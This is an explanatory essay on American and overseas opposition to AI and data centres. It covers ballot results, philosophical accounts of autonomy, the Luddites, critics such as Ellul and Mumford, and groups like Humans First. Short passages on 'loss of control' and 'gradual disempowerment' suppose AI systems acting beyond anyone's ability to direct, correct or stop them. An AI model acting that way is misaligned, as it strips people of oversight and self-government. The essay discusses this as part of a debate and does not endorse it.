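# Opposition to AI and data centres: the arguments that AI will erode human autonomy, and the replies

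## Background: who opposes AI, and what they mean by autonomy

Since 2025, broad public opposition to artificial intelligence (AI) has formed in the United States, much of it over the building of data centres, which house the computers that run AI. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, counts votes in 13 states. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, found one victory for the industry, in Harwood, North Dakota, and put the share of voters who rejected data centres at 77%. Ruddock also reports that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine both want a moratorium, a legal halt to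 new building or permits for a set time or until conditions are met.

Many people who speak against AI say it threatens human independence, identity and self-government. Many voters have more practical reasons. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs alongside local control, and an organiser in northern Florida told Mahoney that people on the doorstep almost always brought up utility bills and data centres. The ballot results are therefore good evidence that people object, but much weaker evidence of why.

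### Data centres and their opponents

A data centre is a building or campus of computers used to train and run AI, and to run other services such as social media and streaming television. To train an AI model, a developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjusts its internal numbers slightly at each step, which can keep thousands of specialised chips busy for weeks or months. Every answer the trained model gives takes more computation, so a service with millions of users needs chips running around the clock. The chips turn nearly all of their electricity into heat, and the operator has to cool them, often with water. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) shows a campus under construction in Hutto, Texas, with a capacity of 600 megawatts. An average American home draws a little over one kilowatt, so at full load the campus would use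 about as much electricity as half a million homes.

According to the Brookings commentary, people who are uneasy about AI in general protest against data centres as a proxy, because they are the most visible part of AI. A resident who dislikes what AI is doing to her job has nobody obvious to petition about it, but a data centre needs land, a permit and a power connection, and she can petition the officials who grant these, some of whom are elected. The proxy explanation doesn't explain all of the opposition, though, since noise, water use and higher bills would be grievances even if the data centre weren't used for AI.

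The main groups of opponents are these:

- Local residents' groups fight particular projects. Conserve Ohio, which Ruddock describes as bipartisan, backed charter changes against the largest data centres in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed.
- On the populist right, the writer Joe Allen, whom Steve Bannon's "War Room" podcast made known nationally, warns audiences of Trump supporters about AI, as Gold reports in *This anti-AI evangelist is growing more popular*.
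- Much of the labour and environmental left has joined in. Climate activists have taken up local fights, according to Yoder (2026), in *Climate activists take on a new foe*, but the unions are split, because construction workers build data centres (Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) covers the quarrel).
- Religious bodies such as the Congress of Christian Leaders have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement in favour of keeping humans in charge of AI.
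- Campaigns to pause AI, among them the group Pause AI, want developers to stop building more powerful systems until there is good reason to think them safe.

The American Federation of Teachers, the Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America also endorsed the declaration. *The data center fight is going global* (Rogers 2026) describes similar fights that have begun in other countries. The groups involved do not all want the same thing. A residents' group achieves its aim if the developer moves to the next county, but that does nothing to advance Pause AI's aims. A construction union may want the data centre built, but on better terms.

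### Techno-pessimism

Many of these opponents are techno-pessimists about AI. They believe that AI, on its present course, will leave people worse off in ways that using it better will not fix on its own. In everyday use, techno-pessimism is broader. The Prindle Institute (2022), an American ethics centre, describes it as a generally bleak disposition toward technological advance.

In *What is Techno-Optimism?* (2022), the philosopher Peter Königs proposed a more exact test of whether someone is an optimist or a pessimist about a technology. One lists the technology's possible outcomes, with how likely each is and how good or bad it would be, and then asks whether its arrival is preferable to the status quo. A pessimist answers no. Königs was replying to Danaher's *Techno-Optimism*, which defines an optimist as someone who thinks technology plays a key role in making good prevail over bad.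 Königs objected that people can have firm expectations about a technology without any opinion on the overall balance of good and bad in the world. In one of his examples, someone who gives a technology about an 80% chance of doing net good and about a 20% chance of ending humankind is a pessimist about it, even though she thinks it will probably turn out well.

The definition used here adds two conditions to Königs's test. "On its present course" includes pessimists who would welcome AI if companies built it more slowly or if someone else owned it. "Better use alone will not cure" excludes critics who blame careless users and think a school rule or some training would fix the problem.

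Doubting that AI works is different from worrying that it will erode autonomy, and in some ways the two positions conflict. Someone who thinks chatbots are overrated should expect them to change little. The worry about autonomy mostly depends on AI being good at things, since few people would let a machine write their letters if it wrote badly. A person can hold both views, usually by adding that employers and governments will impose AI on people whether it works or not.

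A techno-pessimist about AI does not have to dislike technology in general. Königs's test can apply to one technology or to all of them together, and the answers can differ. Allen is a borderline case. He calls himself a Luddite, but he told a congregation in Dallas that he objected to treating AI as a "god" that knows better than people what is good and true, not to modern technology as such.

Techno-pessimists overlap only partly with technical AI safety researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people want and to keep them open to correction. Some of these researchers are techno-pessimists by Königs's test, under which anyone who puts the risk of extinction at 20% qualifies. But their research asks whether a system does what its operators intend. A pessimist can accept that it does and still object to who the operators are, or to what happens to people who no longer do much for themselves.

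### Four things at risk

Critics of AI tend to use "control", "freedom", "autonomy" and "humanity" more or less interchangeably. There are at least four things they could be afraid of losing:

- Personal autonomy is a person's capacity to judge and act from values and reasons that are her own.
- Collective self-government is the power of a community to decide, or refuse, what will shape its common life.
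- Human identity is what people take to be distinctive and valuable in being human, such as judgment, creation, care and relationship.
- Human control over AI systems is people's ability to direct, correct and stop them. In a loss of control, AI systems act outside anyone's control, and nobody can readily regain it.

People can lose one of these and keep the others, and some of the fears rest on opposite assumptions. The Brookings commentary quotes the *Economist*: "Five men control AI. Who controls them?" This complaint about self-government assumes that the five men do control AI, which people worried about loss of control doubt. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, both warn that a few technology companies hold too much power. Better control over AI systems would not address that concern and might make the problem worse, since a perfectly obedient system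 adds to the power of whoever gives it orders.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* opens by comparing personal autonomy with collective self-government. A region that claims autonomy rejects the authority of outsiders, and so does an individual who claims it over some part of her life. The parallel fails in one way that affects what could count as evidence. When an army dictates to a president, an observer can work out which of them is giving the orders. But when a desire controls a person, that desire is also her own, so there is no second party to identify. A woman who suspects that her AI assistant has changed what she wants has nothing comparable to the undisclosed contract that a town can point to.

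### Acting on desires of one's own

Philosophers have worked on this difficulty for fifty years, and they usually begin by separating autonomy from freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes freedom as roughly the ability to act on one's desires, while autonomy concerns whether those desires are authentically one's own. A tool that lets someone do more of what she wants therefore makes her freer, whether or not those wants are her own.

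The most influential account of autonomy goes back to Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a first-order desire. Frankfurt calls it a second-order volition when a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. He imagines two addicts who have the same craving and always give in to it. One hates his addiction and struggles against it, because he wants to be moved by his desire to abstain. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may be very clever about obtaining the drug, but he does not care which of his desires moves him.

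Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin developed this into a model of autonomy. Roughly, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* describes it, a person acts autonomously when a desire moves her to act and, at the second order, she endorses being moved by it. By this standard, if a man talks to a chatbot every night and wishes he didn't, he resembles the unwilling addict, but if he is glad that he does, he acts autonomously, however many hours he spends.

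A standard objection to that second verdict is that a hypnotist could implant the endorsement along with the desire, and the victim would still count as autonomous under the model. Dworkin therefore added a condition of procedural independence, which Vice (1999) sets out in *Personal Autonomy*. It requires that the influences on a person's endorsement not make it alien to her. It is hard to see how to apply this condition, since outside influences shape everyone's values. Philosophers agree that brainwashing and addiction threaten autonomy, but not on why. An AI system that gives someone advice every day is somewhere between a hypnotist and a well-read friend, and the theories differ on such cases.

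Critics have also asked what makes the second-order desire one's own. If the answer is a third-order desire, the same question applies to that desire, and so on without end. Frankfurt replied that the series can end where a person commits herself without reservation and sees no reason to deliberate further. This is a fair description of how people make up their minds, but it doesn't answer the objection about the hypnotist.

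Most accounts of autonomy require competence as well as endorsement. Competence means being able to reason, control oneself and avoid systematic self-deception. The distinction matters for AI because either condition can fail without the other. Manipulation damages the authenticity of what a person wants, while deskilling, the loss of an ability through handing the task to a machine, can damage her competence without changing her values.

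Put this way, autonomy can sound solitary, and many feminist philosophers rejected it for that reason before others revised it as "relational autonomy". Jennifer Nedelsky, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, argued that relationships with parents, teachers, friends and loved ones, not isolation, enable people to be autonomous. If she is right, needing help is not in itself a loss of autonomy, and an argument that AI makes people dependent must also explain what is wrong with dependence on AI.

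The same literature includes an example of dependence that does seem wrong, Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife. She wears the clothes her husband prefers, moves to the city where he has the better job, and hardly forms interests of her own. She does so wholeheartedly, so on Frankfurt's account she may well be autonomous. Many feminist philosophers resist that conclusion. Some of them hold that no preference for subservience can be autonomous, but on that view people seem to lack autonomy merely because they choose badly. Andrea Westlund makes a more modest proposal, that such a woman can be autonomous as long as she is answerable to others for her commitment. One could check this by asking her why she lives as she does and seeing whether she has an answer.

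### Three test cases

In the messages case, a woman lets an AI assistant write all her personal messages, including those to her sister and to a friend whose father has just died. She glances at each and sends it. The assistant does what she asks, so nobody has lost control of anything, and her community governs itself as before. She may have lost personal autonomy, though perhaps only in this part of her life, just as a smoker can run her own affairs well and still be unable to quit. Whether she has lost it depends on details the case leaves out. If she knows what she wants to tell her friend but struggles with the words, the assistant resembles a secretary. If she no longer forms a view until she has read the draft, and trusts the assistant's judgment of her friendships above her own, she is close to the Deferential Wife, and being happy with the arrangement does not settle whether she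 is autonomous. Human identity may also be at issue, if writing to a grieving friend is part of caring for him and not just a way to convey that care.

In the town case, residents learn about a data centre only after their officials have signed the deal. The residents can still form their own wants and judgments, but they have lost a share in collective self-government. They would have lost it even if the data centre turned out to be quiet, clean and good for the town's finances. Mahoney similarly describes Black environmental activists as having long demanded both protection from pollution and a meaningful say in whether the polluting facility gets built at all. This objection hardly depends on what the computers are for, and a town could make the same complaint about a landfill. One reply is that the residents elected those officials, and that representative government means they won't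 be asked about every decision. So the strength of the complaint depends on whether the residents had any real chance to refuse the project.

The rich-society case is the furthest from present experience. AI does all the work, everyone is comfortable, and people decide little. They may still have desires they endorse, about food or music or whom to love, and on Frankfurt's account they can be perfectly autonomous. Marina Oshana, who holds that autonomy requires actual power over the choices that give a life its direction, would probably disagree. Either way, people have lost effective control over the systems that run their society. They might keep a formal right to overrule those systems, but after a generation or two few would know enough to use it. Self-government suffers too. In the town, officials signed a contract that a court or a later council might undo, but in the rich society there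 may never have been a decision to reverse. Academic writers call the slow version of this process gradual disempowerment.

The rich society is also the hardest of the three cases for a techno-pessimist. Königs's test is whether a technology's arrival is preferable to the status quo. If only comfort and safety count, the people in this society are better off than anyone now alive. To call them worse off, a pessimist has to hold that making one's own decisions is part of a good life and not merely a means to one.

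## The older argument that technology escapes human choice

Lewis Mumford, an American historian of technology, argued in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964) that the best life calls for ever more self-direction, and that giving up one's autonomy every day would turn life into "a chronic illness". He admitted that this view was contested. He was one of several writers between the 1860s and the 1970s who argued that people were losing the power to decide what technology did to their lives. Today's critics of AI have inherited much of that argument, and some of them, like Joe Allen, also call themselves Luddites, though the original Luddites argued for something different.

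### What the Luddites demanded

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines, mostly between 1811 and 1813, in the name of a mythical leader called Ned Ludd. The movement began among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, who made stockings on knitting frames that many of them rented from merchants called hosiers. According to Binfield (2004), in *Writings of the Luddites*, the knitters' main grievances were that hosiers used wide frames to make cheap material that was cut and sewn into shoddy stockings, and that they hired people who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship required by law.

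In their declaration of 1 January 1812, reprinted as *A Luddite Manifesto in Nottinghamshire, 1812*, the knitters said they would break frames that made "spurious articles", frames whose owners paid less than the agreed prices, and frames whose workmen did not get their wages in coin. The declaration spared frames that made proper stockings at the proper rate, but in practice these might still be attacked. A reward poster in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* describes five frames that masked men smashed near Nottingham, all of them working at full price. But a magistrate's letter from the following month, in the same collection, gives resentment of the underpaying hosiers as the main motive.

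Smashing frames also made sense as a tactic. Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, called it "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters worked in scattered villages and had no strike fund, so strikes were hard to enforce. Breaking a frame stopped anyone from working it. Hobsbawm also describes earlier machine-breakers in Lancashire who spared spinning jennies with 24 spindles or fewer and destroyed the larger ones, which were suitable only for factories.

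Some Luddites did object to a machine as such. The croppers of Yorkshire, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with enormous hand shears, wanted to get rid of the shearing frame because it did their job. But their quarrel was with particular machines in one trade. In a handbill that circulated in Manchester in 1812, a writer signing as "An Old Weaver" compared the Luddites to ferrymen who rioted over a new bridge, and asked what right a few people had to complain when nearly everyone gained. That is a fair point about cheap goods, but it doesn't answer the knitters, who wanted a say in the terms on which hosiers used knitting frames.

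The Luddites thought they knew exactly who was making the decisions, and they went to those men's workshops at night, so their actions do not imply that technology was out of control. The government sent 12,000 troops against them, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813, as The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* records.

### Five writers on technology out of control

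The idea that machines might escape everyone's control appeared half a century later, in a newspaper letter that was at least partly a joke. Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, published *Darwin Among the Machines* in the Christchurch *Press* on 13 June 1863. He had noticed that people keep and improve the machines that serve them well and drop the others, a process roughly like natural selection in animals. Since machines were improving far faster than any animal, he expected them to become the superior race. He thought people would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably live quite comfortably, because the machines would still need someone to fuel and repair them.

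Butler's remedy was to destroy every machine at once. If anyone replied that this was impossible, he said, that only proved that human servitude had already begun. That doesn't follow, since people couldn't abolish farming either, and this doesn't mean their crops have enslaved them. The letter is stronger on how dependence grows. Each improvement suits somebody, and after enough improvements people depend on machines too heavily to stop. This can happen even if the machines have no desires.

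Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and historian of law, gave the fullest version of the argument in *The Technological Society* (1954). He used "technique" to mean every method that people work out rationally and adopt for its efficiency, including filing systems, propaganda and ways of training athletes as well as machinery. His central claim was that choice among such methods had become automatic. Once people can measure which of two methods works better, he thought, they have nothing left to decide, just as nobody decides that four is more than three. Techniques also create problems that require further techniques. For example, kitchen waste-disposal units pollute rivers, so people have to find a new way to purify the water.

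Later critics have made the most use of Ellul's account of what happens to those who resist. He says a person or country can either stick to traditional or moral means and lose to rivals who use technique, or adopt technique and win but then have to live by its requirements. Either way, he says, there is no real freedom of choice. His examples of what a community could no longer keep out include a highway, a high-tension power line and a dam.

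Ellul often writes as though technique itself chose, demanded and refused things. This makes more sense as shorthand than as a literal claim, which would be absurd. The shorthand describes people under such similar pressures that one can predict what they will do without knowing much about them. Ellul denied that he was a fatalist. In a 1964 foreword, he called his forecast a probability and asked each reader to look for ways to resist.

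Mumford's version is less sweeping, because he thought there were two kinds of technology. Democratic technics are small in scale, and the craftsman or farmer who uses them stays in charge. Authoritarian technics are centralised and very powerful, and he traced them back to the work armies of the first kings, some five thousand years ago. The old system's weakness was that its human parts sometimes disobeyed, and Mumford thought automation was removing that weakness. People consent, he argued, because of a "magnificent bribe": everyone can have food, transport, medicine and entertainment in quantities that once only a few enjoyed, provided they want only what the system supplies. He wanted to keep the real benefits, and his proposals were fairly modest, such as redesigning cities for walkers.

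Ivan Illich, a Catholic priest turned social critic, argued in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) that an enterprise which grows past a certain point first defeats its own purpose and then threatens society. Medicine was his main example. Around 1913, he said, a patient with a standard disease began to have a better than even chance of getting effective treatment from a medical graduate. He thought medicine had crossed a second threshold by the mid-1950s, after which more of it did more harm than good. By then, he argued, doctors were creating new diseases, and families had lost the ability and the standing to care for their own sick. Illich called a society "convivial" if it limited its tools so that they served people in their dealings with one another, rather than serving managers.

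The medical example is less convincing now, because American life expectancy has risen from a little under 70 years in 1955 to about 79. Illich could reply that people spend many of those extra years ill, and he did complain about the cost of prolonging sick lives. His point about families is harder to dismiss, because a treatment can work and still leave relatives with nothing to do.

In 1977 the American political theorist Langdon Winner surveyed this literature in *Autonomous Technology*. He used the title phrase for any view that technology is out of human control. He said that none of these writers thought machines had become entirely independent of human wants. A car still had a driver, but the relation between driver and car was not what people assumed.

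Winner argued that in large technical systems people often adjust their ends to suit the available means, though they usually suppose that they choose the end first. He called this "reverse adaptation". One of his examples is machine-scored school tests. A machine could mark multiple-choice answers but not essays, so the tests left out writing, and teachers then had less reason to teach it, even though nobody had decided that writing mattered less.

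### The argument in premises

These writers disagree about a good deal, but most of what they say fits an argument like this:

1. When people can compare methods, the more efficient one tends to spread.
2. Those who refuse it lose ground to those who adopt it.
3. Institutions and habits then adapt to the new method, including the standards by which people judge success.
4. After that, people can't give the method up at a bearable cost, and they mostly want things that it can supply.
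5. So people no longer choose, in any meaningful way, the ends that their society pursues.

The first two premises mainly concern collective self-government. They describe how a town or country could end up with a technology that most of its members would have preferred to do without. The third and fourth concern personal autonomy. They raise the problem of the hypnotist again, because a system that supplies both the goods and the taste for them can also produce the endorsement. Mumford's bribe is meant to be an example of this.

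Philosophers call the strongest form of the argument technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. Ellul comes close to this view, but Winner does not. He wrote that "somnambulism (rather than determinism)" was the right word for a public that had never tried to steer technology. Illich fits the first premise badly, since a tool that defeats its own purpose is hardly efficient. His view could be reconciled with Ellul's if people judge a tool by a narrow measure, such as the number of operations performed, and keep adopting it after it stops doing them good.

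Theodore Kaczynski, an American mathematician who had read Ellul, drew the most extreme conclusion. In *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995) he claimed that people need to set themselves serious goals and reach them by their own effort, which he called the power process. He argued that industrial society meets their physical needs in exchange for obedience and leaves them with hobbies and careers as substitutes for such goals. He wanted a revolution to destroy the industrial system, and between 1978 and 1995 he killed three people and injured 23 with bombs. The other critics disagree with his aim as well as the murders. Ellul had written that it was "not a question of getting rid of" technique, and Mumford wanted to cut the system back enough to leave room for human choice. Kingsnorth has written that he found some of Kaczynski's analysis convincing, but he rejects the violence.

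### Kingsnorth and AI

Paul Kingsnorth, an English novelist and essayist, has brought this tradition to readers who are worried about AI. He once chained himself to a bridge to stop a road from being built and later converted to Orthodox Christianity, according to *What Moloch Wants* in Cleveland Review of Books. In *Against the Machine* (2025), he uses "the Machine" to mean something close to Ellul's technique, together with the money and culture that sustain it. Wainwright's *Rerouting to find meaning* places him in a line of thinkers that includes Mumford and Simone Weil.

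Kingsnorth's additions to the argument are mostly religious. He argues that the Machine filled the space left when Western societies lost their faith, which somewhat resembles the popes' criticism of a "technocratic paradigm". He sees AI as the Machine's next stage and seriously asks whether engineers who believe they are building a tool are summoning a being with purposes of its own. He advises a kind of asceticism, in which some people will set firm limits, such as refusing to own a smartphone, and others will withdraw from digital technology as far as they can.

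The New Atlantis' *The Cassandra of ‘The Machine’* calls Kingsnorth's critique "frustratingly broad", but allows that he may be right. The breadth is a problem because, if the Machine includes motorways, banking and chatbots, it is hard to say what evidence about chatbots would count for or against the critique. Butler's and Ellul's arguments work even if nothing and nobody intends the result, and Kingsnorth gives up that advantage by suggesting that there is a spirit behind AI. A reader who doesn't share his faith can drop this suggestion and keep all the premises of his argument.

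Mumford's work already contains a more practical reason to think that AI strengthens the old argument. Every earlier system needed many people to run it, and those people could work slowly or go on strike. A system that runs on AI needs fewer of them. Recent academic work on gradual disempowerment starts from much the same idea.

### Is the efficient method really the one that wins?

The first premise assumes that everyone agrees on what to measure. Ellul's comparison with three and four only works once somebody has decided which quantity to count. The wide knitting frame produced more stockings per shilling, but the result might have been different if one counted how long a stocking lasted or what became of the knitter.

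Some scholars hold that society shapes technology. In a well-known 1984 paper, the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker made this case with the early history of the bicycle. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled model because it was fast and a little dangerous. Many other people, including most women, thought it unsafe or could not ride it in the clothes they were expected to wear, so there was no single best bicycle. The air-filled tyre began as a cure for vibration, and sporting riders laughed at it until cyclists using it began to win races. The tyre's success also supports the determinists, because the argument more or less ended once everyone could see that air tyres were faster.

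The philosopher Andrew Feenberg built a political theory on work of this kind. In *Questioning Technology* (1999), he argued that several designs will usually do a job, and that the interests of the people with a say settle which one becomes standard. Afterwards, the choice looks purely technical. He cites the boilers of American steamboats, whose explosions killed or injured thousands of people in the first half of the nineteenth century. Engineers knew how to build safer boilers, but owners did not want to pay for them, and Congress did not pass an effective law until 1852. After that, people took the safety features for granted as part of a boiler. Feenberg concluded that the public can change technology by getting new interests into the design, and that opponents need not choose between accepting a technology and rejecting it.

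Ellul's own evidence also poses a difficulty for his argument. He reported that companies bought patents to keep new machines out of use, and he inferred that capitalism would be "crushed" by technique because it held technique back. Seventy years later, capitalism has outlasted the Soviet system, whose supporters boasted of giving technique free play. Owners can evidently keep an efficient method out of use for a long time if doing so is profitable.

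### Technologies that people refused

The second premise, that refusal means defeat, can be tested more directly, because people have sometimes refused a technology without coming to great harm. In 1830 farm labourers across southern England destroyed threshing machines, which had taken away much of their winter work. Hobsbawm found that they had a surprising amount of help. Some farmers put their machines out in the open for the crowd to break. Many magistrates advised farmers to stop using the machines, until the home secretary, Lord Melbourne, reprimanded the magistrates. In *Captain Swing* (1969) Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the machines did not come back on the old scale. Giving them up did farmers little harm, because labour was cheap, the machines saved little money, and a farmer whose neighbours had also given up theirs was at no disadvantage.

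Austria refused nuclear power after it had built a reactor. In a November 1978 referendum on whether to start up the finished plant at Zwentendorf, 50.5% voted no, and parliament then banned nuclear power stations. The plant has never run. It helped that the decision concerned one plant and was settled by one vote, and that the country had plenty of hydroelectric power and could buy more electricity from its neighbours.

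The third case is international. Chlorofluorocarbons were cheap and very effective refrigerator coolants, but they were destroying the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production, and they later phased it out almost entirely. A handful of companies made most of the world's supply, and substitutes were feasible. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so a government that refused the chemicals did not simply lose the business to one that didn't. Of the three cases, this is the strongest evidence against the second premise, because the parties removed the penalty for refusing.

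### The determinists' answer

Determinists can reasonably reply that Austria kept its electric grid and bought power from countries with reactors, and that the Montreal Protocol replaced one family of chemicals with another. Ellul had already said that his law of irreversible progress applied to techniques as a whole, not to any one of them. He would have seen Feenberg's boilers in much the same way, as a technical answer to a technical problem. He dismissed the hope that some new humanism would take charge of technology as a pious one, with no chance of influencing events.

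The reply makes the thesis hard to disprove. If no single refusal or redesign counts against it, perhaps only a whole society turning away from efficiency would. Ellul thought this had happened once, when the ancient Greeks deliberately kept technique within narrow bounds because they valued self-control more. So even he did not think the process was a law of nature. His claim was about modern societies, which compete with one another far more closely.

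Winner makes a more practical objection to the hopeful view. Existing technologies take up the space and the money, and people who want different ones usually don't know how to build them. He also thought that deciding whether to use a technology mattered far more than deciding how to use it, which seems right about cars but less so about boilers.

Legal limits on a technology can also weaken over time. English law had banned the gig mill, a machine for raising the nap on woollen cloth, since the reign of Edward VI in the mid-sixteenth century. Manufacturers increasingly ignored the ban, and in 1809 Parliament repealed it along with the other old laws that protected woollen workers. In 1812 the croppers of Yorkshire were breaking machines.

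So the second premise looks true of some technologies and false of others, depending on how much the refuser stands to lose and whether rivals can be brought to refuse too. AI is hard to refuse on both counts, because companies and governments expect large advantages from it and no treaty protects those who hold back. A town that votes down a data centre has done what Ellul said a community could no longer do, but it will still be in a country that uses AI. Ellul accepted that refusal on a larger scale would prove him wrong. In his 1964 foreword, he listed three things that could invalidate his forecast: a general war, the intervention of God, and a growing number of people who saw the threat and resolved to change course.

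## How local fights over data centres became a movement against AI

The first campaigns against data centres had little to do with AI. Waging Nonviolence, a magazine about protest movements, describes several early disputes over electricity, water, farmland and secrecy. In one of them, Apple dropped a $1 billion project at Athenry in Ireland in 2018, four years before ChatGPT came out, after objectors had fought its planning approval as far as the Supreme Court.

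### Early fights abroad

Zeewolde, a Dutch town of just over 22,000 people, had the clearest victory. In February 2021, Meta proposed a 200-megawatt data centre on 410 acres of reclaimed farmland outside the town. It would have used at least twice as much electricity as the town. Officials had negotiated with Meta for two years and kept its name out of the public record. Many residents resented the secrecy and disliked giving scarce renewable energy to a foreign company that offered them little in return.

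The town council approved the project in December 2021, days after 20 activists from the climate group Extinction Rebellion occupied the council building's public hall. But within months the Dutch government had stopped new "hyperscale" data centres, the largest kind, and a local party that opposed the project had won a majority on the council. The Senate blocked the sale of some state-owned land that Meta needed, and by July 2022 Meta had given up. The Netherlands now allows hyperscale data centres above 70 megawatts at only two sites.

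As in the town case, officials in Zeewolde had done much of the bargaining before residents were told who the developer was. Residents could still refuse, because an election was coming and the state owned part of the land. Irish campaigners did worse after Athenry. The government responded with legislation that made large applications bypass local councils. Ireland's 2021 pause came from the grid operator, which stopped new connections around Dublin for fear of blackouts, so campaigners had no law to defend when the pause lapsed in December 2025. Data centres used 23% of Irish electricity in 2025, up from 5% a decade earlier.

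In South America the dispute was mostly about water. Campaigners in Uruguay went to court in 2022 to find out what Google was planning, and learned that its data centre's cooling system would use 2 million gallons of drinking water a day. Google went ahead only after agreeing to build a smaller data centre and cool it without water. These changes addressed the campaigners' concerns about their water supply, but would not have answered objections to AI itself.

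### Counting the American fights

Most of the figures in the press about American opposition come from Data Center Watch, which describes itself as a research project of 10a Labs, an AI security company. It has published these estimates of the value of projects that local opposition blocked or delayed:

| Period | Estimated value |
|---|---|
| May 2024 to March 2025 | $64 billion |
| April to June 2025 | $98 billion |
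| All of 2025 | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $68 billion |

The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026) gives the total for 2025. In *Q1 2026* (2026), Data Center Watch counted at least 75 affected projects in the first three months of 2026, the most in any quarter so far. The number fell to 45 in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

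The figures rise unevenly, with a single quarter accounting for $98 billion of the $156 billion in 2025. A few very large projects may explain much of this unevenness, since one campus can cost more than $10 billion.

"Blocked or delayed" is also a loose measure. The estimates appear to include the full value of a project whether its developer abandoned it or waited a few more months for a permit. Sightline, a research company, listed only nine cancelled projects in its own database in February 2026, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Sightline also found that more than a quarter of the 110 data centres due to open in 2025 were late. A project can be late for several reasons at once, such as a shortage of electrical equipment and a lawsuit by the neighbours, and someone has to judge how much of the delay the neighbours caused.

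Outsiders can't easily check those judgments, because Data Center Watch sells its project-level data. Its report on the second quarter of 2025 costs $2,500. Journalists sometimes drop the second half of the phrase, as in the headline of Uko (2026), *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*. The estimates are good enough to show that opposition is causing developers substantial delays and stopping some of their projects, but not how much computing capacity the country will end up without.

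The number of opposition groups is a better measure of how many people are organising. Fortune (2026) reports that Data Center Watch knew of 396 active groups at the end of 2025 and 833 three months later, across 49 states.

### Spring 2026

By the spring, opponents were using local elections and referendums to fight data centres. In April, voters in Festus, Missouri, removed all the council members who had voted for a $6 billion data centre, according to *Anti-Data-Center Revolt Gains Traction*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Nobody had publicly named the company that would run it. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, where developers were building a 1.3-gigawatt data centre for Oracle and OpenAI, voters decided by two to one that the city must ask them before it gives tax incentives to large projects. Business groups challenged the result in court.

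The water utility in Ypsilanti, Michigan, refused for a year to supply water or sewer services to data centres, including one that the University of Michigan was developing with Los Alamos National Laboratory. Mural (2026), in *Harvard scholar*, describes this refusal and some of the ways developers and state politicians have resisted local restrictions. Developers sued Saline Township in Michigan and Chatham County in North Carolina to overturn their zoning decisions. West Virginia passed a law in 2025 that weakened local control over data centres. In Hood County, Texas, officials voted down a six-month moratorium after a state senator urged the attorney general to prevent it.

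Environmental and left-wing groups were important in the cities. Engelfried (2026), in *The data center backlash that's uniting America*, describes how the climate group 350 Seattle and the local Democratic Socialists of America held panel discussions about data centres and AI in autumn 2025. Nobody had yet publicly announced a large data centre in Seattle, and the organisers mainly hoped to help towns in central Washington. In April 2026 residents learned that four companies wanted to build at least five large data centres in the city. Residents sent the council more than 96,000 emails, and Seattle became the largest American city with a data-centre moratorium.

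National organisations mostly got involved later. Michél Legendre of the Dogwood Alliance, which campaigns for southern forests, told Engelfried that the speed of the proposals had caught many groups "flat-footed" and left communities to do the early organising. More than 500 organisations have since joined the Stop Data Centers Coalition, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium. Unions remain split over the construction jobs.

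### Two attacks in April 2026

In San Francisco, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Less than an hour later, he went to the company's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. According to a federal affidavit, he had written about the risk AI poses to humanity. In Indianapolis, someone fired 13 shots at the home of a city councillor who had supported a $500 million data centre, and left a note under the doormat saying "no data centers". Nobody was hurt in either attack.

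*Anti-Data-Center Revolt Gains Traction* treats both attacks as part of the backlash against data centres, but the motives seem to have differed. The man in San Francisco apparently feared AI itself, and he targeted an AI company and the man who runs it. The note in Indianapolis opposed data centres without giving a reason, so its writer could have been worried about electricity bills or human extinction. Pause AI condemned the attack on Altman's home. The movement has mostly acted through petitions, lawsuits, elections and zoning meetings.

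### Humans First

On the right, the most prominent group has been Humans First. By May 2025, Joe Allen was using the phrase to sum up his case against AI, which is largely a case against transhumanism, the aim of using technology to surpass the limits of the human body and mind. He says he began discussing a new organisation that summer with Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that researches AI risks and has a lobbying arm. In January 2026, Zhang and a colleague incorporated in California the organisation that became Humans First. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* gives the fullest account of what happened next.

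Humans First was nonpartisan when it launched in March, with one director for the left and one for the right. Spitfire News attended its town hall in a Manhattan church, where the three organisers who spoke all had a background on the left and Allen sat in the back corner. More than fifty people came, including an engineering student who worried about entry-level jobs and a therapist whose patients were asking chatbots about their personal dilemmas. Nearly everyone raised a hand when asked about mass surveillance. These complaints were about AI, and nobody was proposing to build a hyperscale data centre in that part of New York.

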